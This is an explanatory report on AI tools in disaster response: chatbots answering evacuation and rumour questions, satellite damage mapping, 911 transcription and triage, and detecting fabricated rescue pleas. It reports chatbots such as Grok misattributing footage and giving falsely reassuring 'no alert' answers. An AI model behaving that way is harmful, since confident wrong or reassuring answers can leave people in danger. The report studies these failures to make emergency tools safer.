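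Chatbots that misidentify real footage can discredit victims and witnesses. At least 160 people, most of them children, died in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In different replies, Grok attributed footage from the school to attacks in Pakistan in 2014 and Afghanistan in 2021. It also misidentified photographs of the victims' graves as being from Indonesia, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026). During a flood, the same kind of mistake could lead residents to dismiss a real video of a flooded road.

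The wording and language of a question can change a chatbot's answer. When users asked Grok in English about one AI-generated missile video, it called the video real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel, but when they asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that people should avoid asking "Is this real?" and ask narrower questions, such as what text is visible and which details are too blurred to identify.

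A description can help someone search for the place on a map, but it needs checking. DFRLab found that Grok reported the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" in the airport video, when the only visible text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Grok did better with a claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. It consistently said, in more than 170 replies, that it could not verify the claim.

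Full Fact (2026) found that several other chatbots also gave misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after it had published fact-checks of that material.

### How often chatbots get it wrong

Broader tests give very different error rates, partly because they count different things. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses to prompts about the news, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). In January 2026, the rate was over 28% for 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). These tests focus on false claims, so the rates do not apply to ordinary questions.

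*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers that four assistants gave to questions about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers, which were in 14 languages. Poor sourcing was the most common cause, affecting 31% of answers overall and 72% of Gemini's. A poorly sourced answer may still be true, but someone deciding whether to leave home needs a link to the actual evacuation order.

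Chatbots did better in a more recent test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories in July 2026. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search links did. AI search summaries failed more often than the links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

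Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context. But context is less useful to someone in a hurry. One Meta AI answer presented a false story as real reporting and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph.

NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story that NPR used, but in the first hour of a disaster there may be no fact-checks. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion, told NPR that his research found AI tools less accurate when there are many doubtful sources and few reliable ones. Chatbots are therefore likely to do worse on a new rumour than these results suggest.

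Fadurudeen came closer to emergency conditions by replaying real weather alerts. The assistant without alert access gave 26 falsely reassuring answers, which described calm conditions or no immediate threat rather than stating outright that no alert existed. When told to disclose that it could not see live alerts, the model did so in only 12 of 69 answers, and 31 others were falsely reassuring. The difference between 26 and 31 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction reduced the danger.

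Access to alerts solved that problem, but the assistant still raised some level of alarm about places with no active alert. With neutral instructions, it did so in 28 of 32 test cases, although only once at a level above minor. Adding one sentence that told it to say plainly when there were no alerts reduced the 28 cases to 10, and the system's full instructions reduced them to zero.

These results come from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one late-October week with almost no tornado, tropical storm or fire alerts. Fadurudeen, who built the system, was also the only person to label the answers. The size of the effect may differ for other models or periods, but an assistant without access to alerts has no sound basis for ruling one out.

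### What chatbots can offer the public

The strongest case for an emergency chatbot is that it can help people find services without waiting for someone to answer the phone. The American Red Cross's *Meet Clara, the Red Cross Chatbot* describes Clara as an assistant that guides website visitors to help and information. According to an entry published by the Shorty Awards, Clara works in English and Spanish, searches FEMA data for open shelters, and directs people to food, money and help with cleaning up. Someone who loses their home at 3 a.m., when few offices are open, can still use it.

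Clara also gave people information about shelters and financial assistance during Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster* describes this as a way to counter conspiracy theories, but cites no measurement of its effect on beliefs. Clara may still have been useful, because a family without a home needs to know where to find shelter more than why a conspiracy theory is false. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, doubted that people in a disaster would have the time or resources to consult a chatbot, but thought the idea was worth trying.

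Language support could be especially valuable where local alerts go out only in English. A chatbot can also find facts in languages its user does not read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that AI tools had found and summarised a debunking that existed only in Turkish. But a chatbot may not answer equally well in every language it supports. Dimension Labs, which sells software for analysing chatbot conversations, reports on its sales page that Clara had often been unable to handle people's questions, particularly in Spanish, but gives no failure rate.

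A newer language model might interpret more of those questions correctly. The American Red Cross has won up to $200,000 and technical support from Amazon's cloud business to prototype and test a generative successor called "Clara AI". It could recognise that "somewhere to sleep tonight" means a shelter, but the address should still come from the shelter database, because a model can generate a false one.

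Conversations with AI can also help people judge whether news is false, at least while they are using it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged news headlines with pictures. The AI searched for evidence and discussed each item with them for up to nine rounds. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% during these sessions.

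When participants judged new items alone after a session with the AI, their performance was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start, mainly because they were worse at spotting fakes. Their unaided scores before the sessions did not change significantly. They may therefore have had trouble going back to their own judgement after using the AI, without losing the skill entirely.

The experiment also made the AI look more reliable than it would be in use, because Rani and colleagues removed the six of the 55 original items that the AI had misclassified. Participants therefore never had to resist a confident wrong answer, unlike people who asked about Hawaii's tsunami warning.

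### Answering "Do I need to evacuate?"

The safest design uses the language model to interpret the question and ordinary software to find and display the order. People can then ask in their own words, which they could not do with Cal Fire's chatbot, and the model does not write the most important answer.

1. Ask for the location. The assistant needs an address or evacuation zone, and mapping software should match it to the order's boundary. During the Kamchatka tsunami, warnings differed between coasts, so an answer without a place could be right for one person and wrong for another. Fixing the location in software would also prevent the kind of error that moved a Glasgow fire to Tel Aviv.
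2. Read the official feed. This would have prevented Grok's false cancellation, because the feed would still have listed Hawaii's warning as active. The software must ignore test messages, and it must use the right agency's feed. In California, law enforcement issues evacuation orders, so a weather feed could be empty while a sheriff is telling people to leave.
3. Show the time of issue and the time of the check. Cal Fire's chatbot called a six-day-old report the "latest". Even an hour can be too long. For one fire on July 1, 2026, Cal Fire listed five updates between 5:02 and 5:40 p.m.
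4. Quote the order without rewording it. Even with access to alerts and its full instructions, the assistant that Fadurudeen tested played down three of 66 and addressed the wrong hazard in four. Software that copies the order word for word cannot soften it. For someone who reads another language, it should show the agency's translation, or a clearly marked machine translation beside the original.
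5. Abstain if the feed is old or unreachable. Abstention means declining to answer and pointing to a better source. Fadurudeen began the study after an assistant without alert access stated that Tucson, Arizona, had no active alerts, when the weather service had issued two. A fixed message should replace the model's answer whenever the check fails, since instructions to admit the gap did not work reliably.
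6. Give the emergency number in every reply, and put it first if the person describes immediate danger. In three of the 69 alert cases, Fadurudeen's full system failed and returned no guidance at all, probably because the answers were too long for its output limit. A number stored outside the model would still have appeared.

For an imaginary address, the answer might read:

> Your address is in Zone 12. The Pine County Sheriff issued this order at 5:06 p.m.: "Leave now. Take Route 9 south. Do not use Mill Road." I last checked the order at 5:08 p.m. If you are trapped or need help to leave, call 911.

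If the feed fails, the software should show a different message:

> This service cannot reach the county's evacuation list. Your address may be under an evacuation order. Check the county's alerts page or call its recorded information line. If you are in danger, leave if you can and call 911.

The assistant needs a third message for when it has checked successfully and found no order. The message should name the list it checked and the time of the check, and tell residents not to wait for an order if they see fire or rising water. Fadurudeen recommends distinguishing "no alert found" from "alerts not checked", because a person may stay at home after reading the first but should keep looking for alerts after reading the second.

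### What abstaining too often costs

A chatbot that never answers avoids wrong answers but helps nobody. Adding a vague warning does not solve this. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) does not count a reply as abstention if it answers the question as written without enough caveats or uncertainty.

NewsGuard's audits show the trade-off. Chatbots refused 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. If every answer that did not repeat a false claim was acceptable, the share of acceptable responses also rose, from 51% to 65%. Fewer refusals explain only part of the increase in false claims, because the error rate among answered prompts rose from 26% to 35%. The chatbots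 had gained web access in the meantime, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that this improved some answers and made others worse.

Whether an assistant with outdated evacuation information should answer or abstain depends on what people do next. Suppose that 1,000 people under an evacuation order ask an assistant whose feed has stopped updating. If it abstains, 3% give up looking and stay at home, which leaves 30 people in danger. If it answers from its last copy, half of the people it wrongly tells that there is no order stay at home. Answering therefore leaves 10 people in danger if the copy is wrong for 2% of the 1,000, and 100 if it is wrong for 20%. With these invented rates, abstaining is the better choice once the copy is wrong for more than 6%.

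When a chatbot declines to answer, the resulting calls can also overload emergency lines. If one in ten of the 1,000 people calls 911 to ask about the order, and each call takes three minutes, the calls take up five hours of dispatchers' time. The chatbot's message should therefore send people to a recorded line or alerts page, and tell them to call 911 only if someone is in danger.

When an assistant gives no answer because it does not understand the question, some people are affected more than others. People who asked Cal Fire's chatbot about a "go bag" got less help than those who used its preferred phrase, and people who used Clara in Spanish seem to have had more trouble than those who used it in English. An agency should count unanswered questions by language and wording, since a group that rarely gets an answer can go unnoticed in an overall rate.

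When a feed fails, the assistant's response should depend on the last copy it received. If that copy contained an evacuation order for the address, the assistant should keep showing the order, with its time and a warning that it may have changed. Someone who follows an order that has since ended usually loses some time. If the copy contained no order, the assistant should abstain, because one may have been issued since.

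## AI tools for damage mapping, emergency calls and social media monitoring

Responders use AI to find damaged buildings in satellite images, to help with emergency calls and to search social media for people who need rescuing. An error in these tools can affect people who have never heard of them, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer mostly affects the person who asked. This is because responders use damage maps and ranked lists of calls to help decide which street a crew should reach first.

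### From a satellite image to a damaged building

In the first hours after an earthquake, a satellite can photograph a whole city in one pass, before anyone has checked every street on foot. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reports that official damage maps still come largely from experts who study the images by eye. This work is slow and costly, especially when several disasters happen at once.

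AI tools can map damage by comparing images taken before and after a disaster. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOTOSM), which coordinates volunteer mappers, did this after the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026 with a system called fAIr. One AI model traced the buildings in an older image. Another compared that image with a new one and graded each building's damage as none, minor, major or total. The dataset *2026 Venezuela earthquake* contains the results.

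Microsoft's system, HASTE, needs only the new image, because a clear earlier one may be years old or missing. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, describe its main method:

1. An analyst outlines some patches of intact building, damaged building and background on the new image.
2. The software trains a small model on those patches. It starts afresh for each image, because models trained on past disasters lose accuracy on new ones.
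3. The model labels every pixel in the image.
4. The software lays building outlines from an existing map over the result and calculates a damage score for each building:

score = pixels labelled damaged inside the outline / readable pixels inside the outline.

If 120 of a building's 400 readable pixels are labelled damaged, the building scores 30%. Someone has to choose the score at which a building counts as damaged, and the number of damaged buildings reported in the news depends on that choice.

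After the Myanmar earthquake, Juan Lavista Ferres of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab told Fortune (2025) why the lab starts afresh with each disaster. He said places, disasters and satellite images are "too different" for a standard model to work everywhere. One round of labelling, training and review takes only an hour or two. After the 2023 fire in Lahaina, on Maui, the lab was able to download images at 9 a.m. Pacific time and delivered its assessment by 1 p.m.

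### How far to trust the maps of Venezuela

Two days after the earthquakes, Microsoft had analysed more than 29,000 buildings in the coastal town of Catia La Mar, according to *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (Sanchez, 2026). The next day, *Mapa en 3D revela dimensión de catástrofe en La Guaira* (CR Hoy, 2026) reported that Microsoft's map showed damage to almost 30% of the buildings in La Guaira. A later account from Microsoft's lab covers about 72,000 buildings along that coast. Clouds hid 3,000 of them, and the software flagged 8,400 of the rest (12%) for damage.

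The early figure probably came from a smaller, harder-hit area, though CR Hoy gave it for all of La Guaira. A relief agency that used it to plan shelter for the whole coast would have prepared for two and a half times as many damaged buildings as one that used the second figure.

fAIr's figure for Catia La Mar is close to Microsoft's later one. It graded 3,063 of 24,495 buildings, about 12.5%, as damaged, but only 851 of those as badly damaged or destroyed. Two similar percentages do not prove that the tools flagged the same buildings.

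Robinson and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the Venezuelan map, but they cite an outside check of the lab's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) compared that map with the known condition of health facilities. It flagged only 43% of the damaged facilities, though it correctly left 94% of the undamaged ones unflagged.

If the Venezuelan map had the same error rates, its 8,400 flags would imply that about 11,500 of the 69,000 buildings not hidden by cloud were damaged. The map would have found about 4,950 of these, missed about 6,550 and wrongly flagged about 3,450 intact buildings. Error rates from Turkish clinics may not apply to Venezuelan apartment blocks, so these numbers are only an illustration. They show how a plausible total can hide many mistakes about individual buildings.

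The Turkish map missed buildings partly because the software did not count rubble that had fallen outside a building's outline. Tornado damage seems easier to map. After the 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, a field survey showed that 86% of the buildings the lab had flagged were damaged, and that the lab had flagged 80% of the damaged buildings.

Some earthquake damage is not visible from above. A weak ground floor can collapse while the roof stays intact, and walls can crack inside a building that looks untouched. According to the HOTOSM dataset, much of the damage in Caracas, the capital, was of this kind. fAIr graded 13,827 buildings there as damaged, nearly all of them lightly, while a separate analysis of satellite radar detected no damage in the city. Rescuers cannot tell from these two results which buildings are safe to enter.

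The same radar researchers, Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, estimated that the earthquakes had probably damaged or destroyed 58,870 buildings across the region, according to Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage*. Experts on the ground found conditions consistent with the radar map, but the map distinguished poorly between minor and severe damage, according to a summary of BBC News Mundo's *Satellite map shows scale of destruction in La Guaira* (2026). Search teams need that distinction most of all, because people are more likely to be trapped in a collapsed building than in a cracked one.

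Clouds cause a more obvious gap. After Hurricane Melissa, they hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in the lab's satellite images of Black River, Jamaica. HASTE marks these as unknown. If a map showed them in the same colour as intact buildings, more than half of the buildings would look undamaged without any evidence that they were.

The lab reported that it had found 96% of the damaged buildings visible in Black River and that 82% of the buildings it flagged were damaged. But people had checked the sample by looking at the images, not by visiting the buildings, so these scores measure agreement with what people saw in the same images. Neither the tool nor the people checking it could see damage hidden under a roof.

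### Judging a building by its neighbours

Damaged buildings are usually close together, so a model can score well by relying on the condition of the surrounding buildings instead of the building itself. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models for this shortcut in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*. All nine missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones.

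The researchers then moved pictures of intact buildings into damaged neighbourhoods without changing a pixel of the buildings themselves. For disasters other than floods, the models now called 73% to 87% of them damaged. (Floods are different because the standard damage scale counts water around a building as damage.)

This weakness is easy to miss in the usual test data. In xBD, the main public dataset, only 10% of the buildings damaged by disasters other than floods have mostly intact surroundings. In İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes, 43% of damaged buildings did. Guo and colleagues built an add-on that makes a model give more weight to the building itself, but it reduced errors by only 8% to 18% on buildings that differ from their neighbours.

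HASTE was not among the nine, and training on a single image may make it better or worse in this respect. fAIr's damage model was trained on xBD, which is a reason to suspect it has the same tendency.

Damage maps are more reliable for comparing neighbourhoods than for judging single buildings. In the Turkish check, combining the results over an area raised the share of damaged facilities found from 43% to 71%, but also produced more false alarms. HOTOSM likewise treats its results for single buildings as advisory. An agency can reasonably use such a map to choose which district gets tents first. Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used HASTE's analysis to set priorities in this way, according to a Microsoft report cited in Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). The article gives no evidence that aid arrived sooner as a result.

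Averaging damage over an area also hides a single collapsed block on a street of intact ones. The map's key therefore needs to label unflagged buildings "no damage visible from above", not "undamaged", and nobody should cancel a search because a building has no flag.

HOTOSM's *Validated damage areas* explains that several volunteers look at the images of each area an AI has flagged. If more than half of them see damage, the area counts as confirmed; otherwise it stays "uncertain". This is a sensible way to remove false alarms, but it cannot find damage the software missed, because the volunteers only see flagged areas. To estimate how much was missed, someone has to visit a random sample of unflagged buildings. If inspectors enter 100 of them and find ten badly damaged, the agency can estimate that about 10% of all unflagged buildings are badly damaged.

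Estimates based on a damage map need the same follow-up. On June 29 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used satellite images, AI and engineering assumptions to estimate that the earthquakes had left 1.2 million tonnes of rubble. By mid-July, better images and field checks had raised the figure to 2.1 million, according to UNDP's *The power of data* (2026). The agency had said from the start that the first estimate needed checking on the ground, but a clearance plan based on it would still have provided almost half too few trucks.

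### Transcribing and translating emergency calls

Satellite images arrive hours after a disaster, but emergency calls start within minutes and can overwhelm the people who answer them. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists transcribing, translating and sorting calls among the uses of AI in emergency call centres.

Sumter County, Florida, handles about 80,000 calls a year, and a Motorola system transcribes and summarises every 911 call. The county's 911 coordinator said in Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* that the system also flags phrases such as "cardiac arrest" or "shooting", so that a crew can leave while the operator is still asking questions. The time saved could matter a great deal, but a list of key phrases may miss a cardiac arrest if the caller only says "he's gone blue".

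Researchers measure the accuracy of transcripts by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *EgoEMS* (2025) compared four speech recognition models on ten samples of conversation from emergency medical work. The best, Gemini 2.5, had an error rate of 0.31, or about 31 errors for every 100 words spoken. The samples were not phone calls, and ten is very few, so the figure only suggests that noisy, hurried speech is hard to transcribe.

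An error rate also counts every wrong word equally, even though dropping "not" from "he's not breathing" could lead to a death and dropping "the" from "he's on the floor" does no harm. An AI summary makes such an error harder to notice because it turns a garbled transcript into a tidy sentence. The operator who heard the caller should therefore confirm the address, the danger and the number of people before a crew relies on the summary. Anyone who reads the summary later needs a link to the recording.

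Machine translation saves time when the operator and caller share no language. Route Fifty's *AI-driven 911 translation saves first responders time, money* (2023) reports that, according to officials in one American parish, calling in an interpreter could delay a call by up to a minute and live AI translation was up to 70% faster. The 70% figure is a best case, and a fast translation can still be wrong.

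Some emergency call centres cannot tell how often their machine translation is wrong. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a visit to a 911 centre that serves a city of 900,000 people and uses machine translation for text messages. The software supplier had given the staff no evaluation data. Nobody was measuring whether the tool worked, and no human translator reviewed its output, even afterwards. The tool may be excellent in Spanish but dangerous in another language, and the centre would not find out until something went wrong.

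The centre could run a quick, basic check by asking bilingual staff or hired translators to review 50 old messages in each of its main languages and count the mistakes that would have changed the response. A sample this small could easily miss an error that sends help to the wrong place in one message in 50, but it would expose a language in which the tool fails one time in five. During a live call, the operator can have the tool repeat the address back to the caller while an interpreter joins.

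### Ranking calls by urgency

Software can also estimate how urgent a call is. Cardiac arrest is the best-studied case, since survival depends on someone starting chest compressions quickly. Dispatchers fail to recognise up to 25% of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests during the first call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

A randomised trial from 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model on 5,242 emergency calls. The model recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did on their own, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more than those who did not see them.

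The trial's summary does not include a reason. Dispatchers may have distrusted the alerts, or the alerts may have come after they had decided. Either way, a call centre needs to know whether more patients get help, and a supplier's figure for the model's accuracy doesn't measure that. The centre has to measure what its dispatchers do with the alert. An alert that prompts them to ask "Is his chest moving?" might work better than a warning light, and a trial could compare the two.

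Accents can also cause errors in the transcript, which then make the ranking of calls unreliable. *TRIDENT* (2025) proposes a system for callers with Caribbean accents that combines the words in the transcript, the software's confidence scores for those words, and signs of distress in the voice. If the transcript is garbled but contains fragments that suggest danger, the call moves up the queue and a dispatcher listens to it.

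This rule is better than trusting the transcript because it involves a person when the software can't reliably transcribe the call. But it depends partly on callers sounding distressed, and some people in serious danger speak calmly. If the software also can't transcribe what they say, it may detect no urgency in their words or tone. Low confidence in the transcript should be enough on its own to bring in a dispatcher. Call centres should also compare waiting times across languages and accents, since an overall average could hide a group that waits longer.

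### When AI answers the phone

New Orleans planned to have AI answer a 911 call only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*). Dozens of drivers may call about the same crash, and their calls can delay someone with a different emergency. *911 gets an AI assist* (Poltorak, 2026) explains that the plan was much narrower than a July 2026 newspaper headline suggested, which announced that the city would use AI to answer 911 calls "instead of a human".

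*From 911 to Hospital* (2026) distinguishes AI, which learns patterns from data, from automation, which follows a fixed procedure. New Orleans combines them sensibly, because a fixed rule that anyone can inspect determines when the AI may answer.

The rule can still apply to calls about other emergencies. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, enough for several city blocks, and someone inside it may be calling about a stroke in a nearby flat. The AI should therefore begin by asking whether the call is about the crash, and pass the caller to the front of the human queue unless the answer is a clear yes. A caller who says nothing, or whom the software does not understand, should also go to a person.

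The rule would work badly in a flood, when hundreds of people within 200 metres of each other may call about the same river but each family on a roof needs its own boat. In Kerr County, where flood calls overwhelmed the two dispatchers on duty, an AI that collected each caller's address and the number of people trapped might have helped, but one that treated nearby calls as duplicates could have missed people who needed rescue.

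### How a false plea reaches the rescue map

People who cannot get through to 911 may post a plea on social media instead, as many did during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Located messages from the public also supported search and rescue teams after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, according to Zhou and Zhan. Social sensing systems find such posts and turn them into points on a map. Suppose that this invented post appears during a flood:

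> Water up to our chests, 3 of us in the attic at 418 Pine Street. Mum needs oxygen. Please send a boat

A typical system would process it in these steps:

1. The software collects the post because it contains words such as "water" and "boat".
2. A language model classifies it as a request for rescue.
3. The model extracts the address, the number of people and the medical need.
4. Mapping software converts the address into coordinates.
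5. The system groups the post with others nearby and ranks the group by urgency.
6. A dispatcher sees a red point marked "3 people, oxygen" and sends a boat.

If the post is fabricated, every step still works as designed. The text asks for rescue, Pine Street exists, and the river may have flooded it. Five more fake pleas from nearby addresses would make the point look more urgent. By the last step, the dispatcher sees only a point and a short summary, and can't see which account posted the plea or that it is an hour old.

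False reports can do harm even when they don't mention a specific victim. Zhou and Zhan warn that invented bridge collapses, blocked roads or shortages could distort maps of where responders can go and estimates of what people need. A false report of a blocked road could send later ambulances on a longer route. If other agencies have copied the map, deleting the original post will not correct their copies.

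Each point therefore needs a link to the original post, the time of posting and a status such as "unconfirmed". When staff find that a report is false, the system should remove it from every map, summary and total that used it. Otherwise an agency may still order supplies for nonexistent people days after the hoax was exposed.

### Why AI-text detectors do not solve the problem

A filter that removed AI-written posts would be an easy defence if it worked. Zhou and Zhan tested the idea with CrisisFake, a set of 12,000 texts based on 3,000 real posts from nine disasters between 2012 and 2017. Each real post appears in four versions:

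- the original
- the original after an AI had corrected only its spelling, grammar and punctuation
- a new post that an AI wrote from the same facts
- the same AI post with a touch of fear, sadness, anger or hope added

To stop the AI from copying a person's wording, the researchers reduced each post to a list of facts, such as "earthquake, Philippines, magnitude 7.2, 82 dead". A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote a new post from the list.

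Fourteen configurations of general-purpose detection methods were tested on the texts. Some measured how predictable the words were to a language model, and others asked a model who had written the post. Their AUC scores ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, where guessing would score 0.5, and only two did better than guessing. OSM-Det, a detector made for social media, scored 0.521.

The researchers then tuned each of the fourteen on data from separate disasters so that it would raise few false alarms. The best caught 3.6% of the AI posts but flagged 5.5% of the human ones, so a flag was slight evidence that a person had written the post. Loosening the settings did not help. One configuration caught 99.7% of the AI posts but also flagged 99.8% of the human ones.

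In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 pleas for rescue were fabricated. If AI wrote those 50 and people wrote the rest, OSM-Det at its normal setting would catch about 20 of the fakes and flag about 359 genuine pleas.

OSM-Det seemed to improve greatly when Zhou and Zhan retrained its last stage on disaster posts. Its AUC rose to 0.817, and it caught 28.1% of AI posts while flagging 1.7% of human ones. On the same night it would catch 14 fakes and flag 16 genuine pleas, so more than half of its flags would still be wrong. Even so, an agency might be tempted to buy the tool because of its scores.

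Much of the improvement came from traces of how the researchers made the dataset. When they cleaned the AI posts, they removed invented user names but left the "RT" that marks a repost. A bare "RT" appeared in 10.8% of the AI posts and in none of the human ones. User mentions appeared in about 43% of the original posts but only 6% of the plain AI versions.

To see how much these traces mattered, the researchers built a crude classifier that used seven features, including hashtags, links, dashes and length, instead of the posts' wording. It scored 0.784 at telling original posts from plain AI ones, while the retrained detector scored 0.733. After the researchers removed the traces and retrained the detector, its score on this comparison fell to 0.594, and a hoaxer could remove the same traces by hand in a few seconds.

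Adding emotion also helped AI posts evade detection. One detector caught 3.0% of the plain AI posts and 1.1% of the emotional ones, although the facts and the author were the same. A convincing fake plea for rescue would also be emotional, because real ones often are.

CrisisFake's human posts are old, its AI posts come from one small model, and a detector trained on more varied material may do better. The AI posts also repeat the facts of real ones, so the experiment tests whether software can detect AI-written posts, but not whether it can detect false ones.

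That difference could be fatal for someone who is really trapped. Light proofreading barely changed the detectors' scores, so letting a phone correct spelling adds little risk. Zhou and Zhan did not test translated pleas, or pleas that an AI writes from a few words typed by someone who barely speaks the local language. If an agency rejects whatever the detector flags, better detectors will make it more likely to abandon people who send such pleas.

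### Checking a plea without silencing the sender

Zhou and Zhan conclude that a detector may serve as one uncertain signal among others but should never decide on its own which posts get through. They suggest also looking at the account's history, signs that accounts are acting together, images, and whether the time and place fit. These clues can mislead too, because a person who has just lost their home may be posting from a new account on a borrowed phone.

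Replying is usually the quickest way to check a plea for help. Staff can ask the sender for a phone number, the number of people there and a description of the view from the window. Meanwhile, a colleague can look for a 911 call from the same address, a nearby river gauge or a crew within sight of the street. Shares don't count as further reports, even if 500 people have shared the same plea.

If a boat is free and the trip is safe, it should go without waiting for the plea to be confirmed. When there are more pleas than boats, rescuers can put confirmed pleas ahead of unconfirmed ones of similar urgency. Unconfirmed pleas must not wait indefinitely, because the most isolated people are the least likely to have a neighbour who can back them up, and someone whose phone has died can look much like a hoaxer. A county could commit in advance to checking every unconfirmed address within two hours,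 perhaps with a drone.

### Which tool is easiest to fool

Fabricated input poses a small risk to damage mapping and a large one to social media monitoring. The grades in this table are judgements, because nobody has tested the three tools against the same attack.

| Tool | Exposure to fabricated input | How easily staff can check the output | Most likely serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage mapping | Low: images come from a few known satellite operators | Slow but reliable: the building is still there to inspect | Missing damage that is hidden or isolated |
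| Emergency calls | Medium: anyone can lie, but usually one call at a time | Fast: an operator can ask a question or replay the call | Misunderstanding a caller, or leaving one in the wrong queue |
| Social sensing | High: anyone, anywhere, can post many pleas at almost no cost | Uncertain: the sender may never reply | Sending a crew to a false address, or dismissing a real plea |

Emergency lines may become more exposed to hoaxes if hoaxers use AI voices to place hundreds of calls at once. Operators could still ask each caller something the hoaxer had not prepared for. With a social media post, this kind of questioning can't start until someone replies.

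Coordinators can check the tools' results against each other because the tools draw on different evidence. A caller inside a cracked apartment block can report damage that a satellite cannot detect, and a radar map may show destruction in a district where the phone network is down. Agreement between the tools is useful, but a missing signal often means only that one tool could not detect the damage. If a family in Caracas posts that their ground floor has collapsed and the map shows an intact roof, the coordinator should send someone to look.

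## Deciding whether a tool is ready and supervising its use

An official has to approve a mapping tool before a coordinator can compare its damage map with a family's post, and usually has little information about the tool. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,179 AI products that emergency managers might use. More than 40% were general-purpose products not designed for the field. Most suppliers published no prices, and few offered assurance about their AI governance that a buyer could verify.

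Staff can still use AI at work when their organisation refuses every product. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), which draws on workshops with emergency managers, reports that some staff use language models through personal accounts and enter only public information, because their organisation's guidance is unclear. Nobody tests or logs that use, so a refusal should come with a list of what staff may use instead.

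### From proposal to daily use

A tool that tidies meeting notes needs few of these steps. One that affects who gets help first needs all nine.

1. Define the decision. Write down which decision the tool will influence, who makes it and how quickly. Nobody can test whether a tool "improves awareness", but a call centre can test whether it picks the right call to answer next.
2. Compare the tool with staff who have the same information and the same time, including on a night when every line is busy.
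3. Test it on disasters absent from its training. If pictures of one flood appear in both the training and the test material, the tool may do well only on that flood. The supplier should list the events it used.
4. Feed it fabricated and outdated input, such as an invented plea, last year's evacuation order and a data feed that stopped an hour ago. The tool should keep the source and time visible, and abstain when the feed is dead.
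5. Rehearse with the staff who will use it, including at the end of a night shift. Plant some wrong answers and count how many they catch.
6. Limit what the tool may do without a person's approval.
7. Set the conditions for withdrawing it, and name who can switch it off.
8. Practise the fallback, the procedure that takes over when a tool fails, is withdrawn or loses its connection. Do this without power or a network.
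9. Log every use: the input, the output, the software version, the person's decision and what turned out to be true. Review every disagreement between the person and the tool, and a random sample of agreements, since a mistake they both made will otherwise stay hidden.

The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts, described earlier, shows how to do the second step on live calls. The software analysed the calls, but for half of the calls it flagged, it recorded the alert without showing it to the dispatcher. The researchers could then see what the tool would have added without affecting those calls.

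### What 300 urgent calls can show

Suppose a tool that sorts emergency calls misses none of the n urgent calls in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n for small rates. After 300 urgent calls without a miss, the limit is about 3/300, or 1%.

Urgent calls are a small share of the total. If 2% of calls are urgent, the centre needs about 15,000 calls (300/0.02) to collect 300 urgent ones. That would take about ten weeks in Sumter County, Florida, which has 80,000 calls a year, and 18 months at a centre with 10,000 a year. A test limited to cardiac arrests takes longer. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, about 0.7% of calls (1,110 of 169,049) were confirmed arrests. At that rate, collecting 300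 arrests would take about 46,000 calls.

Someone also has to determine, without relying on the tool, which calls were urgent. A centre that checks only the calls its software flagged will not find the urgent calls the software missed. The Danish researchers used a national register of cardiac arrests as their independent record.

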